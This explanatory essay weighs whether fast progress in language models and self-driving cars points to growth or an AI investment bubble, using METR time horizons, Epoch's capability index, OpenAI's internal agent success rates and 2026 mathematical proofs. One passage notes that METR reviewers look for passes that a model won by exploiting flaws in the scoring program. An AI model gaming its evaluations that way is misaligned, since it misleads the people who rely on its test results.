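# AI progress and the AI investment boom: whether language models and self-driving cars point to continued growth or a bubble

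## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks that otherwise take human thought. Language models, which are programs that write text and computer code, and self-driving cars have both improved quickly in the 2020s. Technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, much of it on data centres full of specialised chips. They expect the systems to keep improving and customers to pay enough to cover the cost. People arguing about whether AI is "a bubble" often treat these two expectations as one, although either could fail without the other.

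The technology was doing very well in the autumn of 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found by working with the company's language model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and bears on how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. By the next day it had passed several checking programs run by independent mathematicians. In September Anthropic's rival OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI put its result into Lean as well, according to Computational Complexity's blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Both problems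 were among the seven Millennium problems, each of which carries a prize of a million dollars. Williams notes that when the Forecasting Research Institute asked people with strong forecasting records for the odds that another of the seven would be solved by the end of the year, they gave 10%.

Investors, meanwhile, were worrying about a crash. Rao (2026) reported their warnings on 7 October in *Investors warn of AI bubble as tech stocks reach record highs*. Two weeks later Ken Griffin, the founder of the hedge fund Citadel, said that AI was "almost certainly" in a bubble. Labia (2026), in *Economic view*, counted three sharp falls in technology shares within a few weeks and could not say whether the latest was the crash investors feared or another false alarm. In the summary of its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the Bank of England reported both that AI capabilities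 had continued to grow since July and that the financing behind them was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

Griffin saw no contradiction between AI transforming the economy and investment in it being a bubble. "Any radical transformation of our economy is generally intertwined with a bubble," he said, as quoted in Hedgeweek's *Citadel’s Ken Griffin warns AI is ‘almost certainly’ in a bubble*. Zhao Ying, who covered the same interview for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, adds that Griffin had dismissed AI as rubbish in January. He still called the investment a bubble after his opinion of the technology had improved.

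### Three meanings of "bubble"

In economics, a bubble is the part of an asset's price that its expected future cash flows cannot justify, though economists have competing formal theories of how bubbles arise. Applied to AI, the claim is that shares in chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers cost more than their future earnings are worth today. That worth depends on when the earnings arrive as well as how large they are. An investor who wants a return of 8% a year should pay about $46 now for $100 that arrives in ten years, and about $32 if the same $100 arrives in fifteen. The five-year delay reduces the value by almost a third. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026) reports Bailey's warning that investors may be pricing in gains that come late or never.

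A figure from late November, a 97% probability that AI was in a bubble in September 2026, also concerns the claim about prices. Economists at Cambridge and London Business School used language models to score 170 years of articles in *The Economist* for signs of speculation (Wilkins, 2026, *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*). The 97% is the top of the study's range of estimates (The Intellectualist, 2026, *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds*). The index may be useful as a warning about markets, but a tally of financial journalism is not evidence about whether next year's models will be better than this year's.

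Other warnings are about overbuild, which means that companies add data centres and chips faster than paying demand arrives. Overbuild can happen without shares being overpriced, since a rich company can cover the loss on a half-empty data centre with profits from advertising or software. Shares can also be overpriced when every data centre is full. Overbuild can happen even if the technology succeeds. The American investor Mark Cuban has warned that rapid advances in AI may leave data centres needing far less than today's vast resources (IBTimes UK, *Mark Cuban Says 'We're in a Bubble'*, 2026). If engineers find a way to produce the same answer with a tenth of the calculation, customers must ask for ten times as many answers to keep the same chips busy. They might well do so, since cheaper answers attract more use, but this is not guaranteed.

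Other people use "bubble" to mean that the technology itself has stopped improving, or soon will. This is a claim about capability, meaning what an AI system can do, as shown by its success on defined tasks. Share prices are poor evidence of capability. Success in mathematics is better evidence, but still limited. Williams raises the possibility that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis does not carry over far beyond mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Capability would then improve quickly on some tasks and not at all on others, and a company that had bought AI to handle customer complaints would gain little from the progress in mathematics.

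### Capability and prices can part ways

The claim about prices and the claim about capability are separate, since each can be true or false whether or not the other is true. Three of the four possible combinations have a reasonably close precedent.

| | Prices hold | Prices crash |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability keeps growing** | Revenue arrives roughly when investors expected it | Revenue comes too late, or goes to other firms (the internet after 2000) |
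| **Capability stalls** | Firms earn steady money from what already works (passenger jets after about 1960) | Customers find that the product falls short and stop buying (expert systems in the late 1980s) |

The internet is a clear example of progress continuing despite a crash. Between March 2000 and October 2002, the Nasdaq Composite, an index weighted towards technology shares, lost more than three quarters of its value. Telecommunications companies had also laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers would yet pay to use, and several went bankrupt. So there was both a bubble and an overbuild. Even so, the number of people online more than doubled between 2000 and 2005, and households replaced dial-up connections with broadband. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90% from their peak while its sales grew every year. By Zhao's account, Griffin wishes he had kept his Amazon shares. But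 investors who bought the whole index at its peak, even if they were right about the internet, had to wait until 2015 for it to regain its March 2000 level.

Expert systems had the opposite outcome. These programs applied rules that engineers had collected from human specialists, and many companies bought them in the 1980s. The rules turned out to be expensive to maintain and useless outside narrow cases, and the market for the special computers that ran the programs collapsed in 1987.

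However, a stall doesn't have to cause a crash. Passenger jets cruise at about the speed they did in 1960, yet the companies that build them became far more valuable over the following decades because airlines wanted many jets that flew at that speed. Jets did improve in other ways, such as fuel use, so the comparison is loose. AI developers could in principle also stop paying for ever larger models and make money from the ones they already have.

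The remaining case is continued growth with prices that hold. Mathis (2026), in *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?*, describes how this might happen. Investors have begun to look for evidence that their money will pay off, and to distinguish between companies, business models and ways of raising money, instead of buying everything with AI in its name. The result could be a soft landing in which weak firms lose their funding and strong ones keep it. The title of CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* describes a slow deflation, which would fall between the two columns of the table.

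### Slowdown, plateau, exponential growth and compounding

"Keeps growing" is too vague for most purposes. Growth can continue and disappoint everyone who paid for more of it.

In a slowdown, capability still rises, but each further gain takes longer than the last. A plateau is a period in which added effort and money bring little new capability. Steady exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so the time it takes to double, called its doubling time, stays constant. Compounding here means that present capability raises the rate of later growth, for example because AI helps to build better AI. A savings account with compound interest at a fixed rate grows at a steady exponential pace, and it would compound in this sense only if a larger balance also earned a higher rate.

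An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose a model can complete tasks that take a skilled person one hour. Researchers call this length the model's time horizon, and they measure it at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Suppose also that the first doubling, to two hours, takes twelve months. On the steady path, every later doubling also takes twelve months. On the compounding path, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and in the slowdown, each takes a third longer than the one before. The table gives the month in which the model reaches each time horizon.

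| Path | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 12 | 28 | 49 | 78 |
| Steady exponential | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 |
| Compounding | 12 | 21 | 28 | 33 |

On a plateau the model might creep from two hours to two and a half, and then stay there however much its developer spent.

The three paths in the table are identical after one doubling. After two, the compounding path is only three months ahead of the steady one, a gap that a noisy test could easily hide. Later the two paths diverge sharply. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each one takes a fraction *r* of the time before it, then *n* doublings take *T*(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*) months. With *T* = 12 and *r* = 0.75, this total never passes 48 months, however large *n* becomes. In the formula, the compounding path therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in the same month that the steady path reaches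 sixteen hours. In practice, chips, electricity or time for experiments would run short first, and *r* would rise.

To show compounding, one needs evidence that the models themselves did part of the work of improvement, and that better models did more of it. A faster pace is also not enough, because it can come from money, as when a developer doubles its budget and its models improve more quickly for a year.

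### How the two technologies work

A language model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict text. A training program takes a passage from a website, a book or computer code, and the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The program then adjusts the numbers slightly to give the actual next word a higher probability, and repeats this over trillions of words. Developers then train the model on tasks. People write or rate sample answers, and where a computer can check answers quickly, the program adjusts the numbers to make successful attempts more likely. Writing code that must pass tests and writing proofs in Lean are both verifiable tasks in this sense, which probably helps explain why models have improved so fast at mathematics.

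The finished model produces text one word at a time. To turn it into an agent, developers run it in a software loop. A user sets a goal, such as repairing a fault in a program, and the model writes a command, perhaps to open a file. The software carries out the command and adds the result to the text in front of the model, which then writes the next command. This repeats until the job is done or the budget runs out. Both training and running a model take compute, the amount of calculation involved. Developers pay the large cost of training before the model has any customers. The cost of running it grows with use, and an agent that works through thousands of steps uses far more compute than a chatbot that answers once.

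A self-driving system also runs in a loop, but a much faster one. Cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, record the surroundings many times a second. Software identifies the road, the signals, and nearby people and vehicles. It estimates where those people and vehicles are likely to go, picks a path, and sets the steering, brakes and power to follow it. Some developers build these stages separately, while others train one large network to go from camera images to a planned path. In both cases, the software learns from recorded and simulated driving. Driver-assistance systems do much of this while a person watches the road and remains responsible. A robotaxi carries passengers with no human driver in the car, although remote staff may advise it when it gets stuck. Rare events matter much more in driving than in most office work because a car at speed can't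 undo a mistake, whereas an agent can often undo a bad edit to a file and try again.

### How the money moves

Most of the money in the AI boom goes towards computing power for language models. It comes from investors, who buy shares and bonds, and from the profits of large technology companies. Much of it reaches cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which own data centres and rent out computing power; the largest are called hyperscalers. Cloud companies spend the money on land, buildings, power equipment and, above all, chips, many of them from Nvidia. AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent the computing power to train and run their models, and sell the use of the models to businesses and the public. Companies at every stage now borrow, and Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) lists bond issues by hyperscalers, chip manufacturers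 and data-centre operators. Repayment depends largely on what customers spend on the models, and Griffin said in October that businesses were looking harder at what they pay OpenAI and Anthropic.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Accountants spread the cost over the asset's useful life. A company that pays $50 billion for chips that last five years may deduct only $10 billion a year from its reported profit, even though it has already spent the cash. Investors therefore also watch free cash flow, the cash from operations left after capex, which can be almost zero even when a company reports record profits.

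Some of the money comes from the "circular" financing that the Bank of England complains about, in which a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, which spends it all on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales and owns a stake in the laboratory, but no outside customer has paid for anything. If the laboratory later earns the money from people who use its models, the arrangement worked much like a loan to a growing business. If it doesn't, the chip maker loses a buyer and the value of its stake at the same time.

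## How fast language models are improving on tests

Investors are paying partly for models that do not exist yet, so the pace of improvement matters to them as much as what today's models can do. The best-known measurement of that pace comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, which publishes a chart of models' time horizons. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, calling METR's work "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". The chart does not measure how long an AI system can work unattended or how much of a job it can take over, although it is easy to misread it that way.

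### How METR builds a time horizon

The method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks, most of them in software. The shortest, such as picking out a certain kind of file from four file names, take a few seconds. Fixing a fault in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. Each task comes with written instructions and a scoring program, so nobody has to judge the work.

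METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years' relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. For the original paper, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. They took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task's length is two hours (the square root of one times four), compared with an ordinary average of two and a half.

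These people are new to the code they work on. On a few fixes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A "two-hour task" takes a capable newcomer two hours, but someone who knew the program well might finish it in under half an hour.

The models attempt the same tasks as agents, several times each. The scoring program marks each run as a pass or a fail, and reviewers look for passes that a model got by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. METR then fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. The formula, which METR (2026) set out in a technical note that March, amounts to

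*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A fitting program searches for the *h* and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, *t*/*h* is 1 and *p* is one half, whatever β is.

The same curve gives the horizon at other success rates. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were roughly a fifth as long as those at 50%, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. On that curve, a model with a one-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a twelve-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a five-hour one. These are averages over many tasks. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, but it passed a third of the tasks of roughly that length every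 time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. When a model succeeds at a task, it is typically several times faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours.

The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling has the same height. If the points fall along a straight line, the doubling time is constant. In March 2025, the line ran from 2019 models to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the doubling time was about seven months.

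### The November 2026 update

In early 2026 the best models started to become too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. In March METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, after correcting a curve-fitting mistake that had made recent models' horizons too long. In May it added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results from a new set of harder tasks. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

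The two end points give a rough check on this. Going from 50 minutes in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is about five doublings in 20 months, or one about every four months on average. A line fitted through many models can easily differ by that much from a line drawn between two, especially when the tasks changed along the way.

The choice of starting year and the choice of tasks both affect the answer. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, it recalculated the trend, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the doubling times in days:

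| Trend fitted to models from | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 | 196 |
| 2023 onwards | 165 | 131 |
| 2024 onwards | 109 | 89 |

The figures in the top row match partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. Below that row, the doubling time is about a fifth shorter with the larger set of tasks. METR attributed the changed estimates mainly to the new tasks and random noise, but it had also switched to new testing software and re-estimated only some of the models. The November figure, about 110 days, is close to the older estimate for models from 2024 onwards, so it supports the view that the fast recent pace has continued but is weak evidence that the pace has risen further during 2026.

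Some news coverage described the new result as a week of work. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, repeated a report by The Information, a technology news site, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. METR counts working hours, so its 27-hour result equals about three and a half eight-hour days, and a 40-hour week is about 50% longer. The headline looks generously rounded up, but this matters little because, at 3.6 months per doubling, models would make up the difference in about two months. The word "finish" is more misleading, because the horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time. If 80% horizons are still about a fifth as long, the same model could manage only tasks of five or six hours at that success rate.

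A one-year forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year, from 27 hours to about 270, or nearly seven working weeks. If it doubles every seven months, as it did earlier, it reaches about 90 hours, a little over two working weeks. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and estimated that the horizon would reach one working month, 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, it would reach 167 hours around September 2027 at the faster pace and around June 2028 at the older one, both earlier than that range.

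This arithmetic can't show that either pace will last, and a single new estimate is a poor reason to switch from one to the other. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) described a January forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra thought the software forecasts were much too conservative. In November, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to the January forecast, though it was measured on different tasks.

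### Epoch's search for acceleration

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, follows a different measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, into one score for each model. This gets round a practical problem: models go from near zero to near full marks on most benchmarks within a few years, so no single benchmark covers a long stretch of progress. Epoch assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, *C*, and the benchmark's difficulty, *D*:

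score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

Here α describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. With α set to 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, a model two units above it scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. Many models have taken overlapping sets of benchmarks, so Epoch can estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together. The zero point and unit size are arbitrary, and Epoch currently sets them so that GPT-5 scores 150.

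Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. Researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a straight line, meaning a constant pace, and the fastest was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. A more flexible curve usually fits past data better, so the researchers compared the curves on prediction instead. They fitted each curve to the early models, checked it against later ones, then added the next model and repeated this, looking mainly at errors over the following six months.

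Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, best predicted progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models, which companies began to release in 2024, write out long intermediate working before they answer. Scores jumped once when these models arrived, and reasoning models have since improved two to three times as fast as the others. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not trained as heavily for these conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

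Two straight lines on a logarithmic scale mean that the time horizon's doubling time dropped once and then stayed constant. This is faster exponential growth, but not compounding, in which the doubling time would keep shrinking. However, several curves that bend upwards throughout predicted almost as well as the two lines, and Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. Its data are strong evidence that models improved faster after 2024 than before, but are not enough to distinguish a single drop in the doubling time from the start of compounding.

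Epoch also warned that the three measures on which progress sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, which have many tasks whose answers can be checked. Progress in other areas may have been slower.

### Few long tasks and rough human times

The set of tasks METR used until November had few of the long tasks that mattered most for measuring the newest models. Only 31 of the 228 took eight hours or longer, and none took more than 30 hours. With so few long tasks, success on a handful of them can change a model's estimated time horizon by hours. Cotra noted that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, its estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over seven, mostly because of a few machine-learning research tasks on which the model had done unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained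 the model on any of the public tasks.

METR's new tasks are meant to address the shortage, though models will outgrow those too if horizons keep doubling every few months. Wide intervals affect the trend less than they affect any single estimate, because much of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the set, and every model faces the same ones. If the long tasks are unusually easy for AI systems, the horizons of all the recent models will be too high. Rapid growth also makes such errors matter less, since at 3.6 months per doubling, an estimate of twice the true horizon makes models look only 3.6 months more advanced than they are.

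The human times are also rough. METR had measured times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others. In its March note, it calculated that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are also the most likely to be overestimates, because an error that lengthens a task's time makes it more likely to rank among the longest. METR thought correcting for this might cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out any cut from zero to 60%.

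*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, carried these uncertainties through the whole calculation and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves changed far more. METR counts only the people who succeeded, and accounting for those who failed lengthened the estimated task times and raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical, by about as much as one person differs from another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

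This pattern makes sense because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the ratio between two models unchanged, and the doubling time depends only on ratios. An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. For instance, METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short by ordinary standards, and the true growth in horizons would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

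Another weak point is the link between a task's length and its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling in length adds the same difficulty. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and climbs steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Horizons rose through most of the 2-to-30-minute range between 2023, when GPT-4's was about 4 minutes, and early 2025, so trends that start in 2023 or 2024 include some easier doublings. Gains since then have been at lengths where difficulty climbs steadily. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and their analysis covers only the older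 tasks.

### Does capability have a scale?

Gregory Lewis (2026) goes further, arguing in *General capability* that nobody can measure the growth of AI capability. Measuring a rate of growth requires a scale with equal steps, such as a thermometer's, where each degree is the same increase in temperature. Lewis argues that no measure of AI has this property. If one pupil gets six out of ten in a mathematics test and another gets four, it does not follow that the first is 50% better at mathematics. The scores rank the pupils but give little information about how far apart they are in ability.

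The ECI's steps look equal, but their spacing depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch assumes. Other curves can fit the benchmark scores just as well and would space the models differently. Measuring capability in hours has a different problem, because the move from Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours, to Opus 4.6, at about twelve, would then be a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined. The ECI chart shows a fairly steady line and METR's chart shows an explosive curve, but Lewis considers them the same picture with the vertical axis stretched. Although both charts show acceleration in 2024, he doubts that they confirm each other, since people design benchmarks to separate current models and a change in the tests could bend both charts at once.

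This is a good argument against the claim that "AI" in general is improving exponentially. It is a much weaker argument against the narrower claim that the software tasks models can complete half the time are doubling in length every few months. An hour of a programmer's work is a real unit with a market price, and METR measures those hours by timing people, so they don't depend on how other models score. The narrower claim is also more useful to an investor.

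Lewis accepts that test results usually rank models correctly, and a correct ranking is enough to argue against a plateau. If capability had stopped rising, new models would keep failing the tasks that old models failed, whatever the scale. Claims of acceleration depend on the scale, because stretching it can make a steady rise appear to speed up or slow down. Epoch's finding of acceleration therefore holds for its particular measures but may not hold for capability in general. The same goes for any claim that progress is slowing.

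### Mathematical proofs as evidence from outside the tests

Two mathematical results from 2026 are stronger evidence than any benchmark score that models can now contribute to mathematics that nobody had been able to do. Benchmarks like those in Epoch's mathematics index consist of questions whose answers people already know, so even a perfect score would show only that a model had caught up with the people who wrote the questions. Nobody knew how to settle the Navier-Stokes problem before September or how to prove the Riemann hypothesis before November, so developers could not have trained a model on the solutions. Test designers also didn't choose the problems to suit current models. Forecasters had thought it unlikely that another Millennium problem would be solved so soon.

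Solved open problems are less useful for measuring how fast models are improving. METR bases a task's length on how long people took to complete it, and nobody had completed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years, so METR can't place it on its chart. Levent Alpöge also worked on that proof with Claude, whereas the models in METR's tests work alone. A time horizon accounts for failed runs as well as successful ones, but the failure rate on open problems is unknown because developers announce the problems their models solve and have little reason to list those they fail to solve.

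Both results are also in Lean, so they are the kind of verifiable task on which Epoch found the acceleration. Models do worse when a computer can't check the answer. In its November study, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

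## How test results compare with performance in real work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions, and a program marks most of the results. Much paid work has neither, since a client's request may leave out much of what the worker needs to know, and the client may not know what a good answer looks like until they see one. Several organisations have tested models on work of this kind, and OpenAI has begun to publish how often its own staff get finished work from its agents. Models are improving quickly on these measures too, but from a much lower level than the horizon chart suggests.

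### From half the time to nearly always

The 27-hour horizon of the best public models describes tasks that they fail half the time. A business that wants to hand over a task without checking the result needs a much higher success rate, and the tasks then have to be much shorter. The simplest estimate assumes that a model runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, counted in skilled-human time. To finish a two-hour task, it must get through the first hour and then the second, so its chance of success is the one-hour chance squared. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of finishing a task of length *t* is

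2^(−*t*/*T*)

With *T* at 27 hours, the risk of failure is about 2.5% per hour. The table compares this model with METR's type of curve, using the slope (β = 0.86) that matches its 2025 results.

| Success rate | Constant risk per hour | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 5.4 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 8 minutes |

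Assuming a constant risk of failure per minute of task length overestimates how often models succeed on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones. When GPT-5 came out, the forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that METR put the model's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. With a constant risk, the 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes. On a task five times as long as its 50% horizon, a model would succeed 3% of the time under constant risk and 20% of the time on METR's curve.

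The likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. Some ten-minute tasks include something a language model can't do at all, while some ten-hour tasks are routine throughout. On most two-hour tasks, GPT-5 either succeeded every time or failed every time, which would be very unlikely if each hour of work carried the same risk of failure. The constant-risk model is still useful for estimating how quickly the length of feasible tasks shrinks as the required success rate rises, though the real figures at 80% and above are probably lower. Nobody has measured the 99% figures in the bottom row, and a few tasks with faulty instructions would be enough to spoil the result.

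### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers now give coding agents much of the work of building new models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the agents finish that work without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the rates for two lengths of task:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
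|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI estimated these lengths, whereas METR times people doing the tasks. A September report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), describes the original method. An AI system reads the record of each session, estimates how long a person would have needed, and decides whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI dropped sessions with an uncertain outcome, which probably favours work with a clear result. It updated the method for the November comparison.

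Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of requests to watch a training run for problems, but on only 25% of requests to write the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's short description of Udinmwen's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half* (2026), its article on the report, presented the second figure as a 75% failure rate. That is probably too harsh, because the 25% also excludes tasks that an agent finished after one correction from a researcher. In the six months before the September report, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

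OpenAI announced in the same report that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day, because OpenAI defines the intern as working under human direction, and the 35% counts only work done without human help.

An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours and the agent has a 46% chance of getting it right. If checking the result takes half an hour, and the researcher does the whole task by hand whenever the agent fails, the researcher spends an average of 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours. The agent saves almost a third of the time. If checking takes an hour and a half, the average rises to 3.1 hours, which is longer than doing the task without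 the agent. The agent saves time only if checking takes less than the success rate times the length of the task, here about 1.4 hours. The value of an unreliable agent therefore depends on how quickly someone can check its work, which is one more reason for it to be most useful in programming.

OpenAI's staff seem to value AI agents highly. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 of them, in which the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to have the best agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, and people who build agents may well overrate them. Stronger evidence is that several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments reported falling attendance in 2026, and one stopped holding them. In interviews, though, researchers criticised the agents' research judgment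 and complained about "AI slop".

### Naam's case against the horizon chart

Three days after the OpenAI report, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside AI companies contradict the horizon chart and the forecasts based on it. Naam converted OpenAI's success rates, and data that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model, into horizons at 80% success. He then compared these with the horizons predicted from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the same models, the predictions were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The prediction for the best model of any company on 1 September was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems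 soon take over AI research, were also more than 100 times as long as the internal ones. According to Naam, the gap between forecast and reality grew between June and October.

The 12-minute figure is believable. Fitting a METR-style curve to OpenAI's two October rates, with three and six hours as typical task lengths, gives an 80% horizon of about 17 minutes and a 50% horizon of about 2.4 hours. Both are far below what one would expect from METR's chart.

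Critics replied that the ECI may not be the right index for the comparison, and they have a point about the largest ratios. Naam's 26.7 hours is an 80%-success estimate extrapolated from index scores, whereas METR measured its similar figure of 27 hours at 50% success. At 80% success, METR's figure falls to about 5.4 hours on its usual slope, which is 27 times Naam's 12 minutes. Using the measured horizon therefore removes most of the 133-fold gap but leaves one close to Naam's ratios for matched models.

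Another reply is that some of the tasks were impossible. Researchers sometimes ask for impossible things, such as an experiment that needs missing data, while test designers try to remove such tasks. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks in both bands were impossible, agents would have finished about 58% and 44% of the possible ones, and the 80% horizon would rise from 17 minutes to about 46. This modest assumption changes the estimate a lot, but closing the gap with test results would require a much larger share of impossible tasks.

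The gap also depends on who is being timed. METR times people who are new to the code, and on a few repairs they took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If OpenAI's time estimates describe a researcher who already knows the project, a task of 2.4 hours inside OpenAI could take a newcomer 12 to 43 hours, and the 50% horizons would then roughly agree. A few repairs are weak evidence for such a large correction, but they show that the two sets of hours may not be comparable.

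Naam's claim that growth is slow is weaker than the claim that there is a gap now. The same fit to OpenAI's March figures gives a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. By October the 50% horizon had risen to 2.4 hours, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon had barely moved. (Assuming a constant risk of failure per hour gives a doubling time of seven to eight months.) Naam found little progress because he looked at 80% success. Agents may have become more able without becoming more reliable, which would matter a great deal to anyone hoping to stop checking their work. Or a fixed share of the tasks may be impossible, which would keep the 80% horizon low however much the models improved. Two bands of task length are too few to show which explanation is right, especially since neither band reached 80% success.

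OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, which makes the trend even harder to interpret. The success rates understate progress if researchers have moved on to harder and vaguer requests as the models improved, but overstate it if they have learned which requests work. Both may be happening at once.

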